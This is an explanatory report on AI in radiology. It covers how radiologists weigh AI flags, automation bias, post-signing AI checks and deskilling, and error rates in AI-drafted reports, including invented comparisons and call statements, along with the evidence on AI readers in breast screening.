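The second row is from a conference abstract in ESR's *Research Presentation Session*, which the AI company Gleamer funded. AUC is the probability that a reader or tool rates a randomly chosen exam with disease as more suspicious than one without. The readers did not have the patients' clinical information, which is one of their main advantages over the software.

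The last two rows come from *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*. In intussusception, one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block it. Among 100 children with the condition and 100 without, the AI alone would find 82 cases and raise 18 false alarms. The three radiologists would find 50 cases and raise 23 false alarms without AI, and find 48 cases and raise 7 false alarms with it. They apparently used the AI's negative results to dismiss their own suspicions, but did not accept enough of its positive results to find more cases. Whether the radiologists with AI did worse than the AI alone depends on how much worse it is to miss a case than to send a healthy child for another test.

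#### Why radiologists gain less than they could

In an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve their performance. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), the researchers found that this was because radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its evidence and their own.

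A calculation shows why the overlap matters. Evidence changes the odds of disease by multiplication:

odds after both = odds before × strength of the radiologist's evidence × strength of the AI's evidence, given what the radiologist already saw

Suppose 10% of similar patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. This raises the odds to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. The AI also gives a positive result, which on its own is six times as common in patients with pneumonia. If the two findings were independent, the odds would rise to 36 to 9, or 80%.

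But the AI may have responded to the same shadow. Suppose that, among patients with this shadow, a positive result is only 1.5 times as common in those with pneumonia as in those without it. The correct odds are then 9 to 9, or 50%, and a radiologist who concludes 80% has counted the shadow twice. The radiologist can also make the opposite error, giving the result too little weight when the AI has picked up something the radiologist did not see. To avoid both errors, the radiologist needs to know what the AI's result is based on, which a score alone does not show.

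Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-analysed data from all 227 radiologists in this research. Averaged over 15 kinds of finding, accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely also gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in that match, which is as large as the average gain. These are associations, and they weaken in some of the smaller subgroups, but they fit the idea that AI makes it more valuable to know when one is likely to be wrong.

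### Do laboratory results carry over to the clinic?

In most of these experiments, disease and AI errors were far more common than they are in a radiologist's daily work. No patient's treatment depended on the readings, and the readers had little time to learn how the software behaved. These differences can affect the results in different directions. Radiologists who use a tool for months may learn where it fails, or may stop checking its output because it is nearly always right.

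*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied actual practice, using 117,063 CT scans for suspected lung clots that 389 radiologists had interpreted at one US health system. The software moved flagged scans up the list and showed an alert with a preview of the suspected clot, so radiologists could see its finding before they began reading. They agreed with 84% of its positive results and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive results in the first year, but only 12% by the second.

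These radiologists therefore do not seem to have underweighted the software after their first year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the fall could reflect learning or automation bias, and their agreement data cannot be used to distinguish the two. Whether the radiologists were right to agree so often depends largely on the software's accuracy. If 15% of the scans showed a clot, as at the Chicago hospital in the previous section, and the software found 90% of them, then accepting 88% of its flags would be justified only if its specificity was about 98%. The pooled specificity that the paper cites for such software is 86%. This product may be much better than that, but if it is not, the radiologists were accepting many false flags.

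Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the software had not flagged. In 54% of these cases, the radiologist and the software agreed that the repeat scan showed no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots before the repeat scan.

Experience also had no clear relationship with how often radiologists agreed with the software in the clinical records, whereas in the laboratory it usually made a difference. Some radiologists in the clinical records rejected half of the positive results and others almost none, a range that an average from six or ten volunteers cannot represent. Those who opened the details of about a quarter of the alerts agreed with the software most often (91%). Agreement was 81% both among those who rarely opened the details and among those who opened them most,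 perhaps because the first group ignored the software and the second checked it closely.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, participants relied more on AI advice when they had less time. If radiologists do the same, laboratory studies without time pressure underestimate how much radiologists rely on AI when they are busy.

People also follow bad advice when it comes from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice reduced accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person. In breast screening, radiologists may even be more sceptical of AI than of their colleagues. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second reader correcting a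 wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from AI as when it came from a colleague.

Laboratory evidence shows that AI can lead experienced radiologists to abandon correct readings, and that the greater danger is disease the AI leaves unmarked. This evidence cannot establish how often this happens in a given department.

### Comparing the report with the AI after signing

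In the third arrangement, the radiologist reads the exam and signs the report without seeing any AI output. Software then compares the report with its own analysis of the images and raises an alert if they disagree. The AI therefore cannot bias the initial reading, and radiologists spend no extra time on exams where the report and the AI agree. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes such a comparison as quality control that interrupts the radiologist only when there may be an error.

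The benefit depends on follow-up. Someone qualified has to review each exam where the software and the report disagree and decide which is right. If the report missed something, a radiologist has to correct it and make sure the referring doctor knows, since a doctor who has already read the report has no reason to reopen it. The doctor then has to contact the patient and arrange the next test. If a department buys the software without assigning these tasks, nobody will act on the possible misses it lists.

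A study presented in 2026 shows what a check of this kind might find. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that software analysed 494,688 routine chest X-rays at 41 hospitals in Poland, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Romania between January 2025 and August 2026. Many of the patients had come for unrelated reasons, such as an injury. Radiologists reviewed the images, and an external panel re-reviewed those the AI had flagged. The hospitals selected 4,288 exams for follow-up, which uncovered 209 previously unknown cancers.

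That is about one cancer for every 2,400 X-rays and one for every 20 follow-ups. Of the 189 patients whose age could be assessed, 45.5% were younger than 55 or older than 75, outside the age limits of the Czech lung screening programme. These patients would have had no other routine way to be diagnosed early.

The hospitals' own radiologists also reviewed the images and would have found some of the 209 cancers without AI, but the study had no comparison group to show how many. Cipriano does not make clear whether the hospitals had signed their reports before the panel looked, so the result is better evidence for a second check of flagged exams than for any exact timing. Daniel Kvak, who presented the study, is chief technology officer of the AI company Carebot.

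Stage at diagnosis is also hard to interpret. The cancer was at stage I, II or III in 44.1% of the patients whose lung cancer was new, but in only 29.3% of those whose doctors already knew of the cancer or had treated it. The second group is a poor comparison because known cancers have had more time to spread. A better one would be new cancers at similar hospitals that did not use the software.

CT scans followed 0 to 29 days after the X-ray. A few weeks' delay is tolerable for a slow-growing lung tumour, and far better than the months that patients in LungIMPACT typically waited for a diagnosis when the report had called a flagged X-ray normal. But for a lung clot, even a few hours may be too long. If the emergency doctor reads a normal report and sends the patient home before the alert arrives that evening, the hospital has to try to reach someone who needs treatment at once.

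AI findings can also be compared with the radiologists' own reading after they have finished it without AI, while there is still time to change the decision. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a breast screening programme that used AI as a safety net after two radiologists had agreed not to recall a woman. If the AI flagged the mammogram as suspicious, an arbitrator reviewed it. This found 0.7 to 1.6 additional cancers per 1,000 women, with few extra recalls. Most of these cancers were invasive, and almost half measured 10 mm or less.

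For urgent exams, a department could do something similar by comparing the report with the AI's findings when the radiologist clicks to sign. If they disagree, the radiologist looks again before the treating doctor sees the report; otherwise it goes out without delay. This would take less time than showing AI marks after every reading, although Pesapane's results suggest that some of the changes radiologists made would be for the worse. It would also not catch disease that both the radiologist and the AI had missed, and radiologists could come to treat the absence of an alert as confirmation. These studies did not measure how carefully radiologists read when they know that a check will follow.

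### Loss of skill and the training of radiologists

Radiologists learn to find disease by searching thousands of images, making mistakes and learning why. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* argues that AI could interrupt this learning. When software moves a scan to the top of the list because of suspected bleeding, the resident already knows what to look for and loses the chance to first assess the scan unprompted. The same concern applies to software that suggests a diagnosis or fills in a standard score before the resident has worked it out.

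The evidence from radiology on loss of skill is so far indirect. In Khoobi and colleagues' experiment, novices gained the most accuracy from AI. In Pesapane's, the least experienced readers followed wrong advice most often. When the AI came first, they did so in 41.7% of readings, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced, although each group had only two people. Both results describe performance with AI. To measure a loss of skill, researchers would have to test the same radiologists without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with colleagues who had not used it. The review lists long-term training outcomes among the questions for future studies.

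Until such studies exist, the case for protecting unaided practice rests on caution, and it is strongest for trainees. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane's team recommends an unaided first reading, a written record of it, and teaching based on cases where the reader's findings differed from the AI's. In a separate opinion piece, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane argues that residents must also learn how a model fails in their local population and how it affects their perception. An unaided first reading slows a resident somewhat, but it keeps them practiced at searching an unmarked image, the skill they will need when the software misses something. It also gives the department a running record of how well each resident reads without help.

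## What does a radiologist check when AI drafts the report?

When a radiologist opens an exam that has an AI-drafted report, the text is ready to edit and sign. Editing usually takes less time than dictating, but the radiologist has to spot errors in sentences that read like a finished report and notice what the draft leaves out.

A radiology report has two main parts. The findings describe what the images show, and the impression, at the end, gives the conclusions. Busy doctors often read the impression first.

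### Three ways to draft a report

Software can write the impression from the radiologist's dictated findings, fill in a template from a detection tool's results, or write a full report from the images. Most published uses are modest, such as filling in templates and standardising terms, according to El Rai and colleagues.

A language model (software trained on large amounts of text to predict the next words) drafts the impression by summarising the radiologist's dictated findings. For the patient with the suspected lung clot, the radiologist might dictate a clot in the right lower lobe, a strained right ventricle and a small nodule in the left lung. The model should list all three, with the clot first. It does not use the images, so it cannot find anything the radiologist missed. It can drop the nodule, put it in the wrong lung or contradict the findings. *RadCoT*, a paper on detecting errors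 in reports, gives examples of such mismatches, including a liver cyst that appears in the findings but not the impression.

Omissions may be the main problem when a model works from text. *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) tested a related task, in which a language model moved the text of existing reports into templates. Residents found content unsupported by the original in 5 of 513 X-ray reports (1.0%) and 6 of 407 CT reports (1.5%). In the 100 results that least resembled their originals, the main error was incomplete transcription in 63, wrong or misplaced text in 29 and invented content in 4.

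To fill in a template, the software first runs a detection tool that checks the images for a fixed list of findings, then turns each positive result into a sentence. The draft therefore repeats the tool's errors. It reports false detections as findings, and when the tool misses a finding, the draft omits it or, worse, includes a standard sentence describing the area as normal. The draft also leaves out anything not on the tool's list.

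Software that drafts a full report goes directly from images to text. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind that Northwestern University built for X-rays. It places the new X-ray on the right half of a square picture and an earlier one on the left. A neural network divides the picture into small patches and converts them into numbers. A language model then writes the report piece by piece, using these numbers, the text it has written so far and a short prompt. The prompt contains the reason for the exam, the type of exam, the time since the earlier one and the name of the radiologist who will interpret it. Newer systems do the same for CT. The one in *NV-Reason-CT* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also gives the language model the three-dimensional position of each part of the scan.

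Developers train these models on past exams and the reports radiologists wrote about them. Those reports contain much that is not in the image, such as comparisons with earlier scans, the patient's history and notes of phone calls. A model trained on them may include such statements even when there was no earlier scan or call.

| Type of draft | What the software uses | Typical errors | What the radiologist has to check |
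|---|---|---|---|
| Impression from dictated findings | The radiologist's own words | Dropped findings, contradictions, wrong side | The impression against the findings |
| Template filled from detection results | The results for a fixed list of findings | False findings, missed findings, nothing about conditions outside the list | Each finding against the image, then the rest of the image |
| Full report from images | The images, sometimes with the history and earlier exams | All of these, plus invented comparisons, history, measurements or calls | Every sentence against the image, the earlier exams and the patient's record, then the rest of the image |

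An impression is the easiest draft to check, because the radiologist has already searched the scan without help and still remembers what it showed. With the other two types, the radiologist may read the AI's conclusions before forming their own, so automation bias can affect the search as it does with marks on an image. Fluent text might strengthen the bias more than a mark would. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

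### Errors in reports written from images

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared chest X-ray reports by five models with those by radiologists for 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists rated all six reports for each patient without knowing who or what had written them. They counted content as invented if no one could have derived it from a single frontal X-ray. The table gives the share of ratings in which a reviewer found invented content or a serious miss, meaning an unacceptable error that mattered clinically.

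| Source of the report | Invented content | Serious miss | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 5 |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 10 |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 275 |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 32 |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 46 |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 19 |

The invented content included comparisons with earlier scans that the models had never received. One MedVersa report, on a patient with a collapsed lung, contained a made-up statement about communication with a physician. Such a false statement is dangerous because readers will assume that the treating doctor already knows. To catch these errors, the radiologist has to remember that they made no call, or see that the list of earlier exams is empty, because a closer look at the image won't reveal them.

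AIRead's 0.3% rate of invented content does not include false findings, such as a pneumothorax reported in a patient who does not have one, because the definition of invented content excludes anything an X-ray could in principle show.

A radiologist in this hospital typically wrote five words, while MedGemma's drafts ran to 275, so checking a draft could take longer than writing the report.

The comparison has some weaknesses. One of the researchers works for the company that makes AIRead. MAIRA-2 is designed to use earlier images and reports but had none here, which may explain some of its invented comparisons. Residents wrote most of the radiologists' reports from the first two years. Reviewers may also have counted a very short report as a miss. Even so, the choice of model makes a large difference, with serious misses ranging from about 1 in 19 ratings to more than 2 in 5.

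A model trained on one hospital system's own exams can come close to that system's radiologists at writing reports. *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes MAIRA-X, a model trained on 3.1 million chest X-ray exams from the Mayo Clinic. Nine radiologists reviewed the original reports and the AI's reports for 600 exams without knowing which was which.

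| Share of reports with | Original reports | AI reports |
|---|---|---|
| A critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one missing sentence | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| At least one sentence that needed correcting | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| No changes needed | 84.5% | 79.4% |

The AI's rate of critical errors was 50% higher than the radiologists', a statistically significant difference, though Sharma and colleagues call the rates comparable. Most of the gap came from omissions. The AI's sentences were nearly as accurate as the radiologists', but it more often left out a finding, a catheter or a tube. An omission, like a missing mark on an image, is harder to catch than a false statement.

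### Changi General Hospital: from two minutes to 32 seconds

Sridharan and colleagues studied template drafting at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists with 9 to 24 years of experience first reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI, in order of arrival. At least four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays with an AI-ordered worklist and a drafting tool.

The detection software looked for ten findings, including pneumothorax, nodules and fluid around the lungs. The drafting tool showed each positive result as a tag, with a probability and a heatmap of the area. The radiologist accepted or rejected each tag, and the tool put the accepted findings into a structured report. The radiologist could type in anything else, such as catheters or bone lesions.

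The table gives the median time from opening an X-ray to finalising its report.

| Triage class | X-rays | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 415 | 2 min | 12 s |
| Non-urgent | 169 | 2 min | 33 s |
| Urgent | 442 | 2 min | 55 s |
| Critical | 28 | 3 min | 1 min 56 s |
| All | 1,054 | 2 min | 32 s |

The software saved the most time where it found nothing. A prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays, cited in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, showed a similar pattern but much smaller savings. AI reduced reading time from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds on X-rays where it found nothing, and saved no time on the others.

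Radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 492 cases (46.7%) and added a finding in 33 (3.1%). In 539 cases (51.1%), the final report agreed fully with the AI. Sridharan and colleagues see the removals as evidence that the radiologists stayed vigilant. If X-rays triaged as normal had no findings to remove, the radiologists removed at least one finding from about three-quarters of the others (492 of 639).

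The removals are weaker evidence about omissions, since only the software's positive findings had tags. Radiologists may have made few additions because the software missed very little, or because they searched less after dealing with the tags. As described in the previous section, experienced mammogram readers found fewer cancers when the AI had left them unmarked.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations or show how many removals were correct. The researchers could have looked for findings that a radiologist reported in the first session and left out in the second, but they did not publish that comparison. It would be especially useful for the 415 X-rays triaged as normal, where half the reports took 12 seconds or less.

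Other limits affect the times. Every radiologist worked without AI first, so they had already seen each X-ray when they used the drafting tool. The four weeks between sessions were enough to forget most chest X-rays, but perhaps not the unusual ones. The patients already had a report from the first session, so less depended on the second. All the radiologists had to use the tool, although some would choose not to in normal practice.

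The researchers took the times from two systems, the PACS in the first session and the AI platform in the second. The PACS appears to have recorded times in whole minutes, while the AI platform recorded seconds. The median of "2 minutes" is therefore imprecise, but rounding could not account for a fall to 32 seconds.

The average turnaround time, measured from the start of the reporting session, fell from 876 minutes to 82, but the reporting times are a better guide to the drafting tool's effect. Each radiologist had about 132 X-rays on average, which would take less than four and a half hours at two minutes each. The average turnaround in the first session was more than 14 hours, so the clock probably also ran while radiologists were doing other things.

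### Prospective studies of full drafts

The time savings were smaller in two studies where AI wrote full drafts from images. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the Janus-Pro-CXR model with 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Two junior radiologists reported each patient's X-ray separately, one with an AI draft and one without. A senior radiologist then reviewed and finalised the reports.

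The average time fell by 18.3%, from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds. *From Bench to Bedside* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported a reduction of 18.5%. Five experts rated the quality of the reports at 4.36 out of 5 with AI and 4.12 without. In 54.3% of cases, most of the experts preferred the AI-assisted report. Most preferred the unedited AI draft to the junior radiologist's unaided report in only 30.4% of cases, so editing seems to have improved the drafts a good deal.

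The drafts also changed the diagnoses. With AI drafts, junior radiologists diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% without, a difference of about 48 patients. No independent test, such as a CT scan, established who had pneumonia, so some of the extra diagnoses could be errors that the drafts introduced. The radiologists also turned cautious statements, such as "possible bilateral bronchitis", into definite ones, which Bai and colleagues attribute to greater confidence. A definite diagnosis may lead a doctor to start treatment without the further test that "possible" might have prompted.

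The study left out patients with earlier chest X-rays, so it could not test how well radiologists notice a false comparison. It also included a second check, the senior radiologist's review, that many departments do not have.

The Northwestern study ran in routine care across a 12-hospital system from November 2023 to April 2024. The draft was ready within seconds of the scan, and radiologists could load it into their usual reporting software. Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using a draft against 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used one. The average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, though the true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no change over the same period.

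A saving of this size matters to patients as well as the department. If it applied to every exam on the busy list from the queueing example, the average wait would fall from 25 minutes to 10.

Radiologists edited the drafts heavily. For a typical chest X-ray, the words they added, deleted or replaced amounted to 31% of the draft's word count. For other X-rays, such as knees and hands, the figure was 63%. Some of these edits were probably stylistic.

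The quality checks found no harm, but neither could detect a small increase in serious errors. Colleagues reviewed 400 reports drafted with AI and 400 written without it, not knowing which were which, and found no significant difference in accuracy. If the rate of serious errors had doubled from 1% to 2%, they would have seen about 8 instead of 4, a difference that could easily be chance. Radiologists later added a correction or other addendum to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones, but addenda would not reveal errors that nobody noticed.

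The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use a draft, and they may have used it more often on simple exams. The matching accounted for whether an X-ray showed the chest, but could not ensure that the exams were equally difficult.

In the same study, the researchers also used the draft text to flag unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention, without showing the alerts to clinicians. The system missed 9 of the 33 cases that radiologists had identified and reported to the treating team. In nearly all of the nine, the radiologist had described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax. A radiologist who started from such a draft would have had to find a faint abnormality and delete a sentence ruling it out.

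### How many draft errors do radiologists catch?

The most direct way to test how well radiologists check drafts is to plant errors in them and count how many remain in the signed reports. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) came close to this. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to write drafts for 20 chest CT scans, based on the original reports, and put one to three errors into half of them. A radiologist and two residents then reported the scans, sometimes from these drafts and sometimes from a standard template for a normal scan.

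The median time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An experienced radiologist found about 8 clinically significant errors in 30 reports written with the draft (0.27 per report) and about 11 in 29 written with the template (0.38 per report), a difference that could be due to chance.

Acosta and colleagues do not report how many of the 8 were planted errors that the readers had missed, so the share of planted errors the readers caught cannot be calculated. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, correct or not, which would have drawn attention to a false finding but not to an omission. Four of the seven researchers, including the senior author, worked for a company that develops radiology AI.

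In a proofreading experiment described in RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), researchers put 150 errors, including omissions, insertions and confusions of left and right, into a set of 200 reports. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while attending radiologists and residents found 80.0%, according to Yi and colleagues. The fastest reader spent 25 seconds on each report.

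These rates are probably higher than in daily work, because the readers' only task was to find errors. The reports were also written by people, and their errors could be found by proofreading the text. If a draft omits a tumour but is otherwise consistent, a radiologist can find the omission only by looking at the images.

Radiologists can introduce errors when they change an AI draft. In the experiment by Khoobi and colleagues in the previous section, readers' changes made AI-filled findings less accurate on balance. Six of the readers reported low trust in the AI, according to EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting*. Distrust may lead a reader to make more changes.

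### Why better drafts can weaken review and still reduce errors

The number of errors that reach the patient depends on both the draft and the review. Leaving aside any errors that the radiologist adds:

signed reports with a serious error = drafts with a serious error × (1 − share of errors caught)

The figures in this table are illustrative.

| Drafts with a serious error | Share caught | Errors corrected per 1,000 reports | Errors signed per 1,000 reports |
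|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| 5% | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| 1% | 30% | 3 | 7 |

If 5% of drafts contain a serious error and radiologists catch 80% of these, 1% of signed reports still contain one. If they review faster and catch only 60%, the rate doubles to 2%.

In the last row, the drafts are better but the review is much worse, with radiologists catching only 30% of the errors. Even so, 0.7% of signed reports contain an error, the lowest rate of the three rows. If radiologists caught no errors, the rate would be 1%, the same as with the poorer drafts and careful review.

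Better drafts can weaken review. A radiologist who signs 100 reports a day would encounter about five serious errors in the poorer drafts and one in the better ones. After weeks of finding almost nothing wrong, the radiologist is likely to check less thoroughly. The remaining errors may also be harder to see. If the developers have eliminated the obvious mistakes, radiologists will catch a smaller share of the rest even if they try just as hard.

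This trade-off may be acceptable while the drafts stay accurate. But suppose a software update or a new type of scanner pushes the error rate back up to 5%. If radiologists still catch only 30% of the errors, 35 of every 1,000 signed reports will contain a serious error, more than three times as many as in the first row. Radiologists would need to notice the change and start checking more carefully, and by then they would be out of practice at finding errors.

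A manager cannot tell from the number of corrections alone whether this is happening. In the table, corrections fall from 40 to 30 per 1,000 because the review gets worse, and from 40 to 3 mainly because the drafts get better.

A department also has to compare edited AI drafts with reports written without AI, which contain errors too. In the Mayo Clinic study, 3.0% of original reports and 4.6% of AI drafts had a critical error. Radiologists editing those drafts would need to catch about 35% of the critical errors to match the original reports.

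The formula assumes that radiologists add no errors and are equally likely to catch every kind of error. Some of the findings that the AI omits will be faint ones that radiologists also tend to miss, so they will rarely catch those omissions. A draft can also include a finding that the radiologist would have overlooked, which the formula does not count as a benefit. Only a study that measures the accuracy of signed reports with and without drafts can show which effect is larger.

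### Designs that make drafts easier to check

Some designs make statements quicker to check, so that radiologists can work faster without missing more errors. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026) proposes a system that links statements in the report to their evidence. If the draft describes a 7 mm nodule, the radiologist could go straight to the image and the measurement. If it describes the nodule as stable, a link would lead to the earlier scan.

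The system would also label each statement with its source. A sentence from the radiologist's dictation needs less checking than one from a detection tool, and a standard sentence from the template may not be based on any examination of the image. Without these labels, all three look the same in the finished text.

Links are particularly useful for catching invented content. Software could block any comparison that it cannot link to a real earlier exam, or any mention of a phone call that has no record. Kazemzadeh and Naderi also propose automatic checks for left-right conflicts and for contradictions between the findings and the impression. Their paper describes a design without clinical results, and both work for the company Xylemed.

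A link can show where a nodule is, but a normal statement such as "no nodules" is harder to support because it refers to the whole of both lungs. Kazemzadeh and Naderi acknowledge that such statements may have no image evidence to link to, and suggest relying on templates, consistency checks and the radiologist's review. Their design therefore helps less with omissions than with false findings. The tags at Changi and the highlighting in Acosta and colleagues' experiment have the same limitation, because they draw attention to what the AI found.

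A department could instead leave the normal statements blank until the radiologist confirms each area. This would prompt the radiologist to look at every area, but it would add time to normal exams, where drafts save the most time. Radiologists might also learn to click through the confirmations without looking at the images.

A model's explanation of its reasoning is a less promising check. NV-Reason-CT can write out its observations and the diagnoses it considered, and in a preliminary study with expert radiologists, the average reported time fell by 50%. But Myronenko and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Radiologists may use the explanation to decide where to look, but they still have to compare it with the scan.

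The simplest safeguard is to have the radiologist dictate the findings and the software draft only the impression. The radiologist then still searches the whole exam without the AI's help, but the department saves less time because dictating the findings is most of the work.

### What a breakthrough designation means

In June 2026, the FDA gave a Breakthrough Device Designation to First Read, Aidoc software that drafts report text for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). In November, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its drafting software, which uses the current image, earlier images and reports, and the patient's history.

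The FDA gives its Breakthrough Device designation to devices that could improve the diagnosis or treatment of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The company gets more contact with the agency during development and priority review when it applies for authorisation. The designation does not mean that the FDA has found the device safe and effective, and it does not allow the company to sell it. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) states that the company's drafting software is for investigational use only and that the FDA has not cleared or approved it. It also states that only 16% of breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation. Some of the other 84% are still in development.

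Harrison.ai reports that its drafts reduced reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. In an internal test on 14 urgent or important findings, the drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. The formula above leaves out this benefit, which could be large. The announcement does not include the number of errors that the drafts introduced or the number of those that radiologists caught, so we cannot judge the overall effect on accuracy.

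Kazemzadeh and Naderi argue that speech transcription, template formatting and AI-suggested findings each need their own validation, and that regulators and hospitals should not treat them as equivalent. A tool that formats a radiologist's dictation can introduce wording errors, while one that writes from images can introduce a diagnosis.

### When the patient reads the report first

The ordering doctor used to be an informal second check on the signed report. A doctor who had examined a painful left knee would notice if the report described the right one, and could call the radiologist before discussing the results with the patient. But patients now see 44% of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does, according to research cited in Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026).

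The doctor can still find the error later and ask for a correction. By then, the patient may have spent a night believing they had cancer, or may have cancelled a follow-up appointment because the report called the scan normal. Patients can spot some mistakes, such as the wrong side or an operation they never had, but few could tell that the report had omitted a nodule.

Some patients ask a chatbot to explain the report. Morris Panner, the president of the imaging software company Intelerad, did this with a scan of his own and learned that he was probably fine. A chatbot that has only the text will repeat any error in it, in language that is easier to understand and perhaps to believe. The radiologist's review before signing is the last time anyone compares the report with the images before these patients read it.

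## When can an exam go with fewer readers, or none?

Breast screening has produced most of the evidence on reducing human reading. In many European programmes, two people independently read every mammogram (double reading), although nearly all mammograms are normal. If the readers disagree, the exam goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a panel decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Programmes can use AI in four ways, from adding it as a reader to leaving some exams with no human reader.

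| Arrangement | People who read each exam | Who could still catch a cancer that the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI as an added reader | Two, plus a reviewer if only the AI is suspicious | Both readers |
| AI in place of the second reader | One, plus arbitration if the reader and the AI disagree | The one reader |
| AI chooses between single and double reading | One if the AI rates the exam low-risk, two if high-risk | The one reader, who may know that the AI rated the exam low-risk |
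| AI issues the normal result | None if low-risk, one or two otherwise | No one |

People can still dismiss the AI's false alarms in all four. Only the cancers it misses become harder to catch, so the evidence on missed cancers matters most.

### AI as an added reader

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, tested an added reader on 10,889 women in the Aberdeen area of Scotland. Two people read each mammogram without AI. If they did not recall the woman but the AI would have, reviewers looked again. They reviewed 1,345 exams, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers, on top of the 106 that routine reading had found. That is about 120 extra reviews per cancer, but most took 30 seconds or less. The arrangement added 6% to the reading workload and 11% to recalls.

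The much larger PRAIM study also used AI to check radiologists' normal readings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites. Vara's software tagged the least suspicious 57% of exams as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing unless a radiologist called the exam normal. It then displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

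At least one radiologist used the software for 260,739 of the women. In this group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their assessment after 1,077. This led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected, although the second radiologist might have flagged some of them. Only follow-up can show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts also pointed to cancer.

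With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same number of women either way. However, over half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cancers would never have caused harm.

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to open each exam in the AI software, and some used it to read the exams it tagged normal but read the rest in their usual viewer. This left more cancers in the comparison group, so the raw detection rates, 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, differ by less than the reported 17.6%. That figure depends on a statistical adjustment for the AI's tag and for who read the exam. It held up in several checks, but a randomised trial would not have needed the adjustment.

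### One reader plus AI

Replacing the second reader with AI removes up to half of the radiologists' screen readings. Among the same women in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

This arrangement depends heavily on arbitration, as Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) showed in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They replaced the second reader's opinion with that of Google's AI on past mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs of readers then arbitrated as they would in practice. Google staff took part in the study.

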